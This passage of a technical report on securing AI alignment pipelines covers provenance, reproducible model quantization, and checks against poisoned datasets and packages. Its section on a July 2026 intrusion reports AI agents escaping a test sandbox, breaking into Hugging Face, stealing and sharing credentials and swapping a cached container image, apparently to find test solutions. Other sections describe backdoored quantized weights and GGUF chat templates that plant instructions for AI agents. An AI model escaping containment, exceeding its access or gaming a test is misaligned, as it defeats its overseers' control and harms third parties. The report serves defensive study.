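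An attestation can be accurate even when an input has been poisoned. If the university group downloads its prompts through a mirror whose operator has altered them, the platform hashes the altered file and lists `c02e…`. The company can discover that the dataset is compromised only by comparing `c02e…` with the digest from the prompts' original publisher. SLSA deliberately grades each artifact separately from its dependencies, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. A reward model with level 3 provenance can therefore come from a dataset that has no provenance.

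A dishonest annotator is harder to catch, because there is no clean original to compare with. The digest of batch 2 matches the file the contractor delivered, and the reversed labels are what the contractor wrote. Linking each batch to its annotator may discourage cheating and helps with recalling the affected batches afterwards, but finding the bad labels requires another method, such as having several people judge the same pairs.

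If an intruder controls the builder, the provenance record may be false. In the SolarWinds attack, an example SLSA gives, intruders compromised the company's build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. A provenance record from such a platform could list the right inputs and carry a valid signature. Level 3 makes this harder by keeping the signing key away from the build steps, but it still depends on the platform being secure. Provenance can also be valid when the output is malicious, as it was for the malware published in packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

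An independent rebuild reduces reliance on any one builder, and it is much easier for a dataset than for a model. The filtering script in the example can be written to give identical output every time. The company could run it on the same labels and answers, perhaps in minutes on a laptop, and compare the output's digest with `7f3a…`. If the digests match, the university's platform added nothing at that stage. The comparison doesn't cover the AI judge's decisions, which may vary slightly from run to run, so the group should publish them in a separate file and list its digest among the dependencies.

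## Converted and quantized copies of signed weights

Many users of an open model never run the weights its publisher signed. Suppose the company in Shanghai wants to use a chat model with 70 billion parameters to judge answers. The developer signs the full-precision weights, which take up 131 gigabytes, but the company's graphics card holds only 48. The company instead downloads a compressed copy of about 40 gigabytes from a volunteer on the hub. The copy's digest can't match anything in the developer's manifest, because compression has changed nearly every byte.

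The volunteer can sign the copy to show who made it, but the volunteer's signature on a backdoored copy would be equally valid. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) argues that the only way to link the copy to the signed original is to repeat the conversion and compare the results, as the company could do with the university group's filtering script. That works only if an honest conversion gives the same bytes every time.

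### Quantization and the GGUF format

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Published weights usually have 16 bits each, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, supports versions with 1.5 to 8 bits. In a typical 4-bit version, a small block of weights shares one scale, and each weight becomes a small whole number called a code:

$$\text{weight} \approx \text{scale} \times \text{code}$$

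With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 get the codes 6, −2 and 1, and the model computes with 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05. The quantizing program searches for the scale that minimizes each block's total error. It can use an importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text, to count some errors more heavily than others.

The result is usually a GGUF file, the format that llama.cpp uses. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that GGUF puts the weights, the chat template and other metadata into a single file, while other formats spread them over several. This is convenient, but the company then gets its chat template from the volunteer too.

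### Repeating somebody else's conversion

Liu and Tsai write the quantized file *Q* as the output of a transformation *T*:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

*W* is the full-precision weights, θ is the recipe (which precision each tensor gets), *C* is the importance matrix, and *M* is the template, tokenizer and other metadata. *E* is the environment, which consists of the program's release, the compiler, the compiler settings and the processor type. The Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of files that a third party can recreate bit for bit.

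In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two without GGUF weights and examined one file from each of the rest. The rate was 0 out of 198. They also counted how many repositories provided each kind of information:

| Information available | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and any importance matrix, counting weights in the original model's repository | 148 |
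| The same, counting only full-precision weights in the GGUF repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release used | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting | 0 |

A rate of zero was close to inevitable, because Liu and Tsai required a record of the environment and GGUF has no field for it. The rate therefore measures how well people document their conversions. Liu and Tsai found that they could still recreate at least three of the 198 files by guessing the missing settings.

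They made the attempt with four repositories from one unusually open publisher, who names the llama.cpp release and provides the full-precision weights and the importance matrix. They took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the published information and the standard recipe, they recreated one of the eight files. Two undisclosed settings accounted for most of the failures:

- **The recipe.** The label on the 4-bit files, Q4_K_M, refers to a standard mix of precisions. For three of the models, the publisher had used a different mix, for example by keeping some tensors at full precision. A verifier can read these choices from the finished file, but the model's page doesn't list them.
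- **Floating-point contraction.** This compiler setting controls how the processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, and five matched on arm64 processors, which Apple uses. The table shows how many tensors matched in five of the eight files.

| File (tensors) | x86, published information only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and contraction off |
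|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4-bit (335) | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit (441) | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 8-bit (335) | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit (339) | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit (339) | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

The one tensor that did not match in the Qwen3.5 0.8B 8-bit file contains blocks of zeros, for which the two processor types write different codes with the same meaning. The failure with the 4-bit file of Qwen2.5 7B is more serious. That file comes from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the machine that compiles it, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the publisher's file.

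Publishers also have to release the importance matrix itself. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors.

Even a perfect match links the quantized file only to the 16-bit GGUF file the volunteer started from, which the volunteer usually also made. To connect the quantized file to the developer's signature, someone must also repeat that earlier conversion. Liu and Tsai did this for one model and got a bit-for-bit identical file.

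### Rounding and the scale search

Computers round the results of arithmetic to a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding after each operation turns the product 5.6088 into 5.61 and gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Contraction means combining the two operations into one so that the result is rounded only once. Compilers for arm64 do this by default, but the standard x86 build of recent llama.cpp releases doesn't.

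*Reproducible floating-point results* (2025), a proposal to the C++ standards committee, gives a short geometry program as an example. The program prints a distance of 0.0999997, 0.0999999 or 0.1 depending on the compiler and its options, and the C++ standard permits all three results.

Such small differences seldom matter, but when two candidate scales have almost the same error, a change in rounding can alter which one the scale search picks. The new scale can then change the codes in its block. Liu and Tsai compared four quantization types between the default x86 and arm64 builds, and three gave different files. In the 4-bit file, only 0.22% of the weights differed, mostly by tiny amounts, but that is enough to change the digest completely.

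When they turned contraction off, all four types gave identical files on both platforms. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on one collection of text. Larger models could behave differently, though there is no obvious reason why they should. In September 2026, a proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open.

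### What Debian does differently

Software distributors face the same problem when they turn source code into programs. Cannon explains in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026) that a reproducible build lets independent parties check that a package matches its source, and so detect tampering during the build. PyPI still has no defined way to do this.

Debian went much further in May, when its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now keeps a new package out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, if nobody can reproduce it. Gevers (2026) added in *Re: bits from the release team* that there would be exceptions, which he hoped would become fewer. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, Debian's servers rebuild packages using a record of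 the original build environment, and had reproduced more than 98% of those planned for the next release.

Debian's builds were easier to make reproducible in one respect. heise's *Debian 14* lists typical reasons why two builds differ, such as timestamps, random build identifiers and file order. Developers can standardise these without affecting what the program does. In a quantized model, the differences are in the weights themselves, so they can't be standardised in the same way. Whoever makes the files has to record the environment or choose settings that give the same result everywhere.

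Debian also has a release team that can refuse a package. Most of the GGUF files in Liu and Tsai's survey come from 61 independent publishers, and no one can make them keep records. A hub could display a badge for files that someone has reproduced, which might persuade some publishers to keep records.

### Exact comparison or statistical detection

If honest conversions can differ, a verifier might accept small differences and look for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested this by changing random 4-bit codes by one step. Each change moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far as typical rounding differences. Simply counting large changes detected the tampering once it affected 0.02% of the weights, provided the verifier knew which environments to compare. A verifier who had to allow for many environments could miss changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about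 two million in their small model.

A targeted attack needed far less change to the weights. With a few tiny edits, Liu and Tsai changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts without raising any of their statistics. One altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They therefore recommend exact comparison, where a single edit changes the digest.

Checking a random sample of the file saves little work. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If someone has altered 100 of these groups, a verifier has to recompute about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of catching one. That is only 3% of the file, but the verifier would still need the full-precision weights for comparison, and anyone who has already downloaded those might as well repeat the whole conversion.

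Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest listing all the inputs and settings. Independent parties would then repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log, so most users would not have to repeat it themselves. One honest party is enough to expose a false copy. A tool called ggufpacker already records the inputs and confirms on several machines that its output files are identical.

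It would be simpler for the company in Shanghai to download the signed weights and quantize them itself. llama.cpp does this on an ordinary processor, so the weights don't have to fit on the graphics card. The company loses the volunteer's carefully chosen recipe and importance matrix, and has to download 131 gigabytes instead of 40, but it no longer has to trust the volunteer or find out which compiler they used.

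### Weights prepared to misbehave after quantization

A faithful conversion of a malicious model is still malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare weights that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once a user quantizes them to GGUF. The attack was demonstrated on three language models and nine quantization types. Its measured effect was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

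Nobody in this case tampers with the conversion, so repeating it gives the same malicious file and the digests match. The company wouldn't be safer if it quantized the model itself. The result also weakens a common reason for trusting quantized models, that somebody has tested the original. A team should run its safety tests on the file it will use. Such an attack may not be easy to carry out, since Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a half-billion-parameter model and didn't get a working attack.

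A dishonest volunteer could also choose the importance matrix to cause harm. If the manifest includes the matrix's digest, others can repeat the conversion with the same matrix, but they can't learn from this whether the matrix is benign.

### Five malicious GGUF models

The GGUF attacks found on Hugging Face so far did not change the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. The number of infected computers is unknown, and the title overstates the harm because one person can download a model several times and a download doesn't mean that the malware ran.

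Three of the models had chat templates with hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The other two had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, where programs that run models don't look. Loading either file wasn't enough to start the trojan. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the account uploaded these two files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November with ones meant to get users to start the trojan.

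A company that had pinned the first upload would have avoided the altered template but still had the trojan on its disk.

KIberblick checked again on 29 November. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another registry, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file without downloading it, because the SHA-256 digest in Ollama's manifest matched the malicious file's. A team can also search its own caches for known bad files by comparing digests.

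Düzgün's figures come from one researcher, and Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had not officially confirmed them. The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and found about one malicious repository in 45,000. This rate is a minimum because the scanner read only the beginning and end of each file, so it could not have detected altered weights. It would also have missed any template changed after the scan.

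In an earlier survey, *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson analysed metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files listed in January 2026. He inspected the roughly 50 distinct templates that remained after removing duplicates, found nothing malicious, and concluded that attackers weren't yet using this method. His program read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it would have missed a trojan at the end.

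Because of these attacks, a team that repeats a conversion has to check more than the tensors. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's local path into the metadata, which changes the digest of the whole file. That comparison would accept a file with faithful weights but a malicious template before them and a trojan after them. The team also has to confirm that the file ends where the last tensor does, and compare the template with the one in the developer's signed release. Instead of comparing templates, it can have llama.cpp ignore the embedded one and load the signed one from a separate file.

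## Validly signed but malicious: compromises of package repositories and a model hub

An attacker who takes over a publisher's release process doesn't have to forge a signature, because the process signs the attacker's files as the publisher's own. The best-documented cases involve software packages, which developers download from registries such as PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript). Alignment pipelines also depend on such packages, and an attacker could take over a dataset's release process in much the same way.

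### TanStack

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of TanStack's JavaScript packages on npm within six minutes. One of the packages normally gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The malware stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it, and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

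The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance attestations. As SLSA (2026) explains, the attacker had planted code in a build cache that TanStack's release workflow later loaded. The attestations therefore named the right repository, workflow and build service, and a user who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted every malicious version.

Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, described the attestations as SLSA level 3. SLSA disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at level 2. TanStack's build platform shared its cache between builds and let the build steps reach the signing credentials, both of which level 3 prohibits. A level 3 platform would have blocked this attack, but it would still build and sign malicious source code.

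The one clear warning sign was that both workflow runs that produced the malicious packages failed, even though new versions appeared on npm while they were running. SLSA notes that an alert for this combination could have caught the attack within minutes, but the standard provenance verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

Outside researchers found the malware. According to TanStack's own account, reprinted in traeai's *Postmortem*, they did so in less than 20 minutes, but the account's timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious files appeared. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases, but it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which drew attention to it. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

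The malicious files remained installable for hours after they were discovered. npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove them. When TanStack published its account, it didn't know how many people had downloaded the files.

A training cluster can have the same weakness as TanStack's build platform. If experimental jobs and official training runs share a writable cache, an experimental job can alter a preference dataset that an official run later loads. The cluster could then truthfully attest that the official script trained the reward model on the official machines, even though the dataset had been altered.

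### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many language models in the same way, for example to have one of them judge pairs of answers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker put two versions on PyPI that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* records more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI says it quarantined the packages, blocking further downloads, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count of 119,000 better. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would have had only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes. In 152 minutes they would have had about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that.

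This matches PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the latest version. The number of affected people is probably smaller than 119,000, since mirrors and malware scanners also download new releases, and one person may install a package many times.

The attacker had stolen LiteLLM's upload credentials, so PyPI accepted the malicious files as genuine releases. The project had not yet set up signed releases that users could check. Provenance would have been more useful here than at TanStack, because the malicious versions never went through LiteLLM's normal release workflow, and an attacker with only upload credentials can't produce an attestation from that workflow.

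LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived upload passwords with short-lived credentials for a specific workflow. TanStack was already using a similar arrangement on npm when an attacker took a short-lived credential from its running workflow. The feature protects against leaked passwords that stay valid for months, but not against malicious code inside the release process.

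Dholakia and Jaff trace the theft to an unpinned copy of Trivy, a security scanner, in LiteLLM's build system. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the build system gave it access to the release passwords. Users who installed LiteLLM without pinning its version were then exposed as well.

PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Afterwards, LiteLLM's developers and an outside firm, Veria Labs, checked the last 20 versions and found no signs of compromise. They also confirmed that nobody had added malicious code to the project's main branch, so comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the difference.

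The Trivy compromise also led to malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package. They remained available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, although reports from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine.

### PyTorch, xz and Ultralytics

In December 2022, Linux users who installed the nightly test build of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, also received a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept the genuine torchtriton on its own server, but the installer gave priority to a package of the same name that someone had uploaded to PyPI. The malicious package was available from 25 to 30 December and had more than 2,000 downloads. PyTorch's own files were intact, so checking them alone would not have detected it.

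In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor into xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The signatures on the two malicious releases were genuine, because the attacker had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the public repository. The backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, until Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached the test versions of several Linux distributions, but not their main stable releases.

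Ultralytics, which makes a popular image-recognition library, suffered both kinds of attack in December 2024. Two malicious versions came through a poisoned build cache and had valid provenance. The first was available for about 12 hours and the second for about one. A user reported that the package didn't match the code in the public repository. Days later, the attacker used a stolen password to upload two more versions, which had no provenance. All four contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

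### Waiting before adopting a new version

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", in which the user tells the installer to ignore any version published in the last few days so that others have time to find malware first. A three-day wait would have protected users from the malicious versions of TanStack, LiteLLM, telnyx and Ultralytics. It would have protected PyTorch users for only part of the five days and been far too short for the xz backdoor. Most Linux users avoided that backdoor because stable distributions wait months before adopting new versions.

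The main drawback is that urgent security fixes also arrive late. PyPI advises users to scan for known vulnerabilities as well, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

If everyone waited to install new versions, there might be nobody to notice the malware. This is a smaller problem when automated scanners examine new packages, as Kurmi reports StepSecurity's did with TanStack. But the LiteLLM reports came from concerned users, and some of those reports would probably have come later if nobody had installed the new version.

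A waiting period also needs a reliable publication date. The installer gets this date from the registry or mirror, so a malicious mirror could present a new file as an old one. Git commit dates are no more reliable, since whoever makes a commit can choose its date. A team that wants to wait before using a new revision of a dataset should count from the day it first saw that revision.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

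In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems after escaping from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the test's solutions. The intrusion into Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the hub. The agents were active inside the company's infrastructure for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

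Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity earlier, on 27 June, but staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.

The companies established what had happened in stages:

- **16 July.** Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that the hub runs for users). It said its own container images and published packages were "verified clean".
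- **27 July.** The company published a detailed account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. No other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published a technical report, which says that the agents changed a private source-code repository at Hugging Face and proposed the change for inclusion. Nobody merged or released it.

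Some second-hand accounts are more reassuring than the evidence supports. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a changed repository and a deleted branch. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports the narrower finding that no unauthorised change shipped, which fits both companies' accounts.

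The agents could also have altered public artifacts without breaking into the hub. OpenAI reports that the agents found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with each other. An agent could have used one of these credentials to upload an altered reward model under the account owner's name.

Hugging Face's statement presumably means that the agents didn't alter the models and datasets people use. It can't mean that they added nothing to public repositories, because they stored stolen data and exchanged commands in public dataset repositories.

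Some evidence suggests that the agents weren't trying to do damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to poison a dataset would have used the same access differently.

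### What a finding of no tampering needs

Hugging Face's 16 July claim about its own packages and container images is stronger than its claim about public models and datasets. It could compare the packages and images it had published with the digests it expected, and noze reports that they matched. For public models and datasets, the company said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The strength of that claim depends on what the company examined among the hub's millions of repositories.

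To rule out tampering with a public artifact, an investigator would need:

- a digest from before the intrusion, stored where the intruder couldn't change it;
- a fresh hash of the stored data, not just its recorded digest;
- a complete list of new revisions and moved labels, because a stolen user credential allows uploads that look ordinary;
- the same checks on copies in the content delivery network and on automatic conversions, such as Parquet versions of datasets.

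Server logs can help with the list of revisions, provided the intruder couldn't edit them. An outside review adds some assurance. Grafana Labs, a software company also affected by the TanStack attack, gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings.

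Users can check part of the result of Hugging Face's investigation themselves. If the company in Shanghai saved its reward model's digest before the intrusion, it can compare that digest with a fresh download's and doesn't have to rely on the investigation for that file.

Many users together could check a large part of the hub. Suppose an intruder altered *m* files, and users hold old digests for a random share *p* of all files. If everyone compares them, the chance that every alteration goes unnoticed is

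$$(1-p)^m$$

If users have recorded digests for 10% of files and an attacker alters 20 files at random, the chance that none of the altered files has a recorded digest is about 12%. Detection may be more likely in practice, because a popular reward model is both a more attractive target and more likely to have users who recorded its digest.

Users also need to show that their digests predate the intrusion, which an entry in a public transparency log would prove. Files first uploaded during the intrusion have no older public digest, so only their publishers can check them against the originals. If the hub sent an altered copy to just one user, that user has to hash the copy they received, because other people's digests can't reveal the change.

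### A swapped image in a mirror's cache

The closest thing to tampering in transit in these incidents happened inside OpenAI. Its test environment downloaded software through an internal mirror that cached copies. From 9 July, an agent tried to replace a trusted container image (a packaged software environment) in this cache. It succeeded, leaving its own image in the mirror under the trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran it.

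The publisher's original image remained intact, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong, but a machine that requested the image by name from the mirror could have received the substitute. Requesting the exact digest would have exposed the swap. A waiting period would not have helped, because the substitute appeared under the name of an established image.

### Which checks would have worked

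The table assumes the user pinned a good version before the attack and somebody carries out each check. "Passes" means that the malicious file would have satisfied the check. The last row describes something that could have happened at Hugging Face but has not been reported.

| Case | Pinned digest | Signature | Provenance | Transparency log | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly | Stops it | Stops it, if PyTorch signs the genuine package | Stops it, if the user requires PyTorch's workflow | Could alert PyTorch to the impostor | Only delays it |
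| xz | Stops it until the user upgrades | Passes | Could reveal that the archive doesn't match the repository | Passes | Too short |
| Ultralytics, first two versions | Stops it | Automatic signature passes | Passes | Could alert the publisher | Stops it |
| LiteLLM | Stops it | Stops it, if the signing key is outside the build system | Stops it, if the user requires the normal workflow | Could alert the publisher | Stops it |
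| TanStack | Stops it | Automatic signature passes | Passes | Could alert the publisher | Stops it |
| Image in OpenAI's cache | Stops it | Stops it, if the user expects the right signer | Stops it, if the user requires the right workflow | Stops it, if the user requires a logged digest | No effect |
| Altered model uploaded with a stolen hub credential | Stops it | Stops it, unless the hub signs every upload automatically | Stops it, if the user requires the right training record | Could alert the publisher | Helps only if somebody notices in time |

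Pinning works best, though a team that first pinned LiteLLM during the attack would have pinned the malware. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to record installed packages, lists only names and versions. A secure lock file must also include digests.

Signatures don't protect users when the attacker controls the system that does the signing. A maintainer who signed each TanStack release by hand, with a key kept offline, might have noticed releases that nobody had planned. But signing by hand takes time and requires looking after a long-lived key, which is why projects automate it. It also wouldn't have helped with xz, where the maintainer was the attacker.

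The transparency log column applies only if the publisher reads the log. TanStack could have noticed 84 unexpected entries within minutes if it had been monitoring the log.

### From malware to altered preference data

People discovered most of these attacks because the malicious code did something noticeable. TanStack's malware broke tests, and xz's slowed down logins. A preference dataset with reversed labels doesn't run any code, so it causes no such symptoms. Its effect appears only after a team has trained a model on it, and a backdoor may go unnoticed even then.

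A short waiting period is therefore much less useful for data. As a rough model, suppose that discovery is equally likely on any day and takes *τ* days on average. The chance that somebody finds the problem within a wait of *W* days is

$$1 - e^{-W/\tau}$$

A three-day wait is almost certain to be enough for malware that people find in three hours on average. The faulty scores in UltraFeedback remained in place for about three months. If such faults take 90 days to find on average, a three-day wait would catch only 3% of them, and a team would have to wait about 207 days to catch 90%. One accidental error is a weak basis for that average, and a deliberately hidden fault would probably take longer to find.

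The delay also helps the defender. Malware can steal passwords as soon as a package is installed, so a digest check the next morning comes too late. Altered preference data does no harm until training starts, so a team can download a dataset in June, compare its digest just before a training run in July, and still prevent the damage. Even after training, the team can discard the model if it discovers the alteration before release.

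Malware in a package can also lead to altered data. The LiteLLM and TanStack attacks stole credentials from developers' machines, and PyPI describes how attackers use stolen credentials to compromise further packages. If a victim's machine also held a write token for a model hub, the attacker could replace that person's datasets and reward models. A team investigating an infected machine should therefore check what its hub accounts have published since the infection.

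### Recorded tampering in transit

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone altering preference data or model weights on their way from the publisher to a user. The swapped image at OpenAI came close, but it was a software environment and apparently nobody used it. Carlini and colleagues also found no sign of an attack when they searched two image datasets for replaced pictures, as described earlier.

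The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such tampering doesn't happen, because few people would notice it. Common download tools don't compare digests by default, and a user who finds a mismatch may blame a broken connection or an outdated mirror. If there were 50 attacks and each independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 61% chance that none of them became public.

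An absence of reported tampering is stronger evidence against crude attacks on popular files than against targeted ones. A mirror that sent everyone an altered copy of a well-known model would eventually reach a user who compared it with the original. An operator who sent the altered copy to only one company would be much harder to catch, especially if that company never hashed the file.

Attackers may also have had little reason to tamper with preference data. Stealing credentials or mining cryptocurrency can be profitable within hours, whereas altered preference data might produce a useful backdoor months later, or never. An attacker who wants to influence one particular model and can wait might still find tampering worthwhile.

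## Checks at each step of an alignment pipeline

Suppose the company in Shanghai now trains its own reward model. It downloads version 1.1 of the university group's preference dataset and another developer's 140-gigabyte base checkpoint through the mirror. It trains the reward model on the dataset, then uses the reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. After each round, it sends the new language model to 200 machines, which generate the answers for the next round.

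Before downloading anything, two engineers fetch the signed manifests from the publishers' hub pages over a connection that bypasses the mirror. They check the signatures against public keys saved from earlier releases, then write the exact revisions, digests and expected signers into a lock file in the company's code repository. A second person must approve any change to this file, and training jobs can read it but not edit it. If a publisher doesn't sign its manifests, the engineers record the digests shown on the hub as a weaker substitute.

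| Step | What the company checks | Source of the trusted value | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Every file's digest, and whether files are missing or extra | Lock file | The files stay in quarantine |
| Conversion for training | Sorted row digests before and after | The verified download | The company fixes the converter and repeats the step |
| Start of reward model training | Prepared dataset and base checkpoint | Lock file, with the prepared copy's digest added after conversion | The job stops and somebody investigates |
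| Start of reinforcement learning | Reward model, base checkpoint and prompts | The company's own signature on the reward model; lock file for the rest | The job stops |
| Delivery to the 200 machines | The new checkpoint's digest and round number | A manifest signed by the training system | The machine discards the copy and reports it |

If a downloaded file's digest doesn't match the lock file, the engineers can compare it with the digests of older revisions on the hub. If one matches, the mirror is probably just out of date. If none matches, they should keep the file as evidence, tell the publisher and download from the hub directly. They should never edit the lock file to match the downloaded file.

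The reward model has no published digest because the company has just made it. The training system therefore has to hash and sign it as soon as training ends.

### Checking again at every load

A file can change after it passes its check, especially on a shared disk, and the download tool won't hash it again. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking artifacts before every use if possible, because insiders can alter them too. They cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

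If a program hashes a file and then reopens it to load it, somebody could swap the file in between. The program should instead read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and build the model from them. Spoczynski and Melara point out that the data could still be tampered with while it moves from the processor's memory to the GPU. This attack requires access to the machine's memory or internal connections, so most teams should secure the shared disk first.

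Some systems save time by recording that a file has already passed a check. Spoczynski and Melara warn that this record becomes stale if the file later changes, and that attackers may target the record. The file's modification date doesn't reliably show whether it has changed, because someone who can write to the file can usually reset the date.

Gan and Ghodsi's system adds up row digests as the training job reads the data, then compares the total with the signed one at the end. By then the model has trained on any altered rows, so if the totals differ, the company has to discard it. A preference dataset of 60,000 pairs at 5 kilobytes each takes up only 300 megabytes, so the company can load it all into memory and check it before training starts.

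### The cost of hashing 140 gigabytes

The time for a full check is the file's size divided by the speed of the slower operation, reading or hashing:

| Speed | One check of 140 GB | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 GB/s, typical of a hard disk | 11 min 40 s | 3 h 53 min |
| 2 GB/s, typical of a solid-state drive | 1 min 10 s | 23 min |
| 10 GB/s, fast storage with parallel hashing | 14 s | 4 min 40 s |

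Published figures for hashing on ordinary processors fall within this range. Hashing 140 gigabytes would take up to seven minutes at the rate Gan and Ghodsi measured for GPT2-XL, which they list at 8.6 gigabytes. Spoczynski and Melara estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which works out to 50 to 100 seconds for 140 gigabytes. Part of the difference comes from the choice of hash function, since many modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256.

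The extra waiting time can be much shorter than the table suggests, because the program has to read the file anyway and can hash it as it loads. If the disk delivers 1 gigabyte per second and the processor can hash 2, the load still takes about 140 seconds. A separate check beforehand would add another 140 seconds.

Separate checks take longer when many machines share a disk. If 64 machines each read the full checkpoint and the disk delivers 20 gigabytes per second in total, one pass takes about seven and a half minutes, and a separate check doubles that. Machines that need only some of the shards can hash only those, if the manifest lists a digest for each shard.

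A 70-second check adds less than 0.03% to a three-day training run, so the time it takes is no reason to skip it. The delay matters more for a service that starts new machines whenever demand rises.

### INTELLECT-2

The company Prime Intellect faced the delivery problem with machines it didn't own. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematical and coding problems. Trusted central machines updated the weights, while volunteers' machines around the world, called workers, generated the answers.

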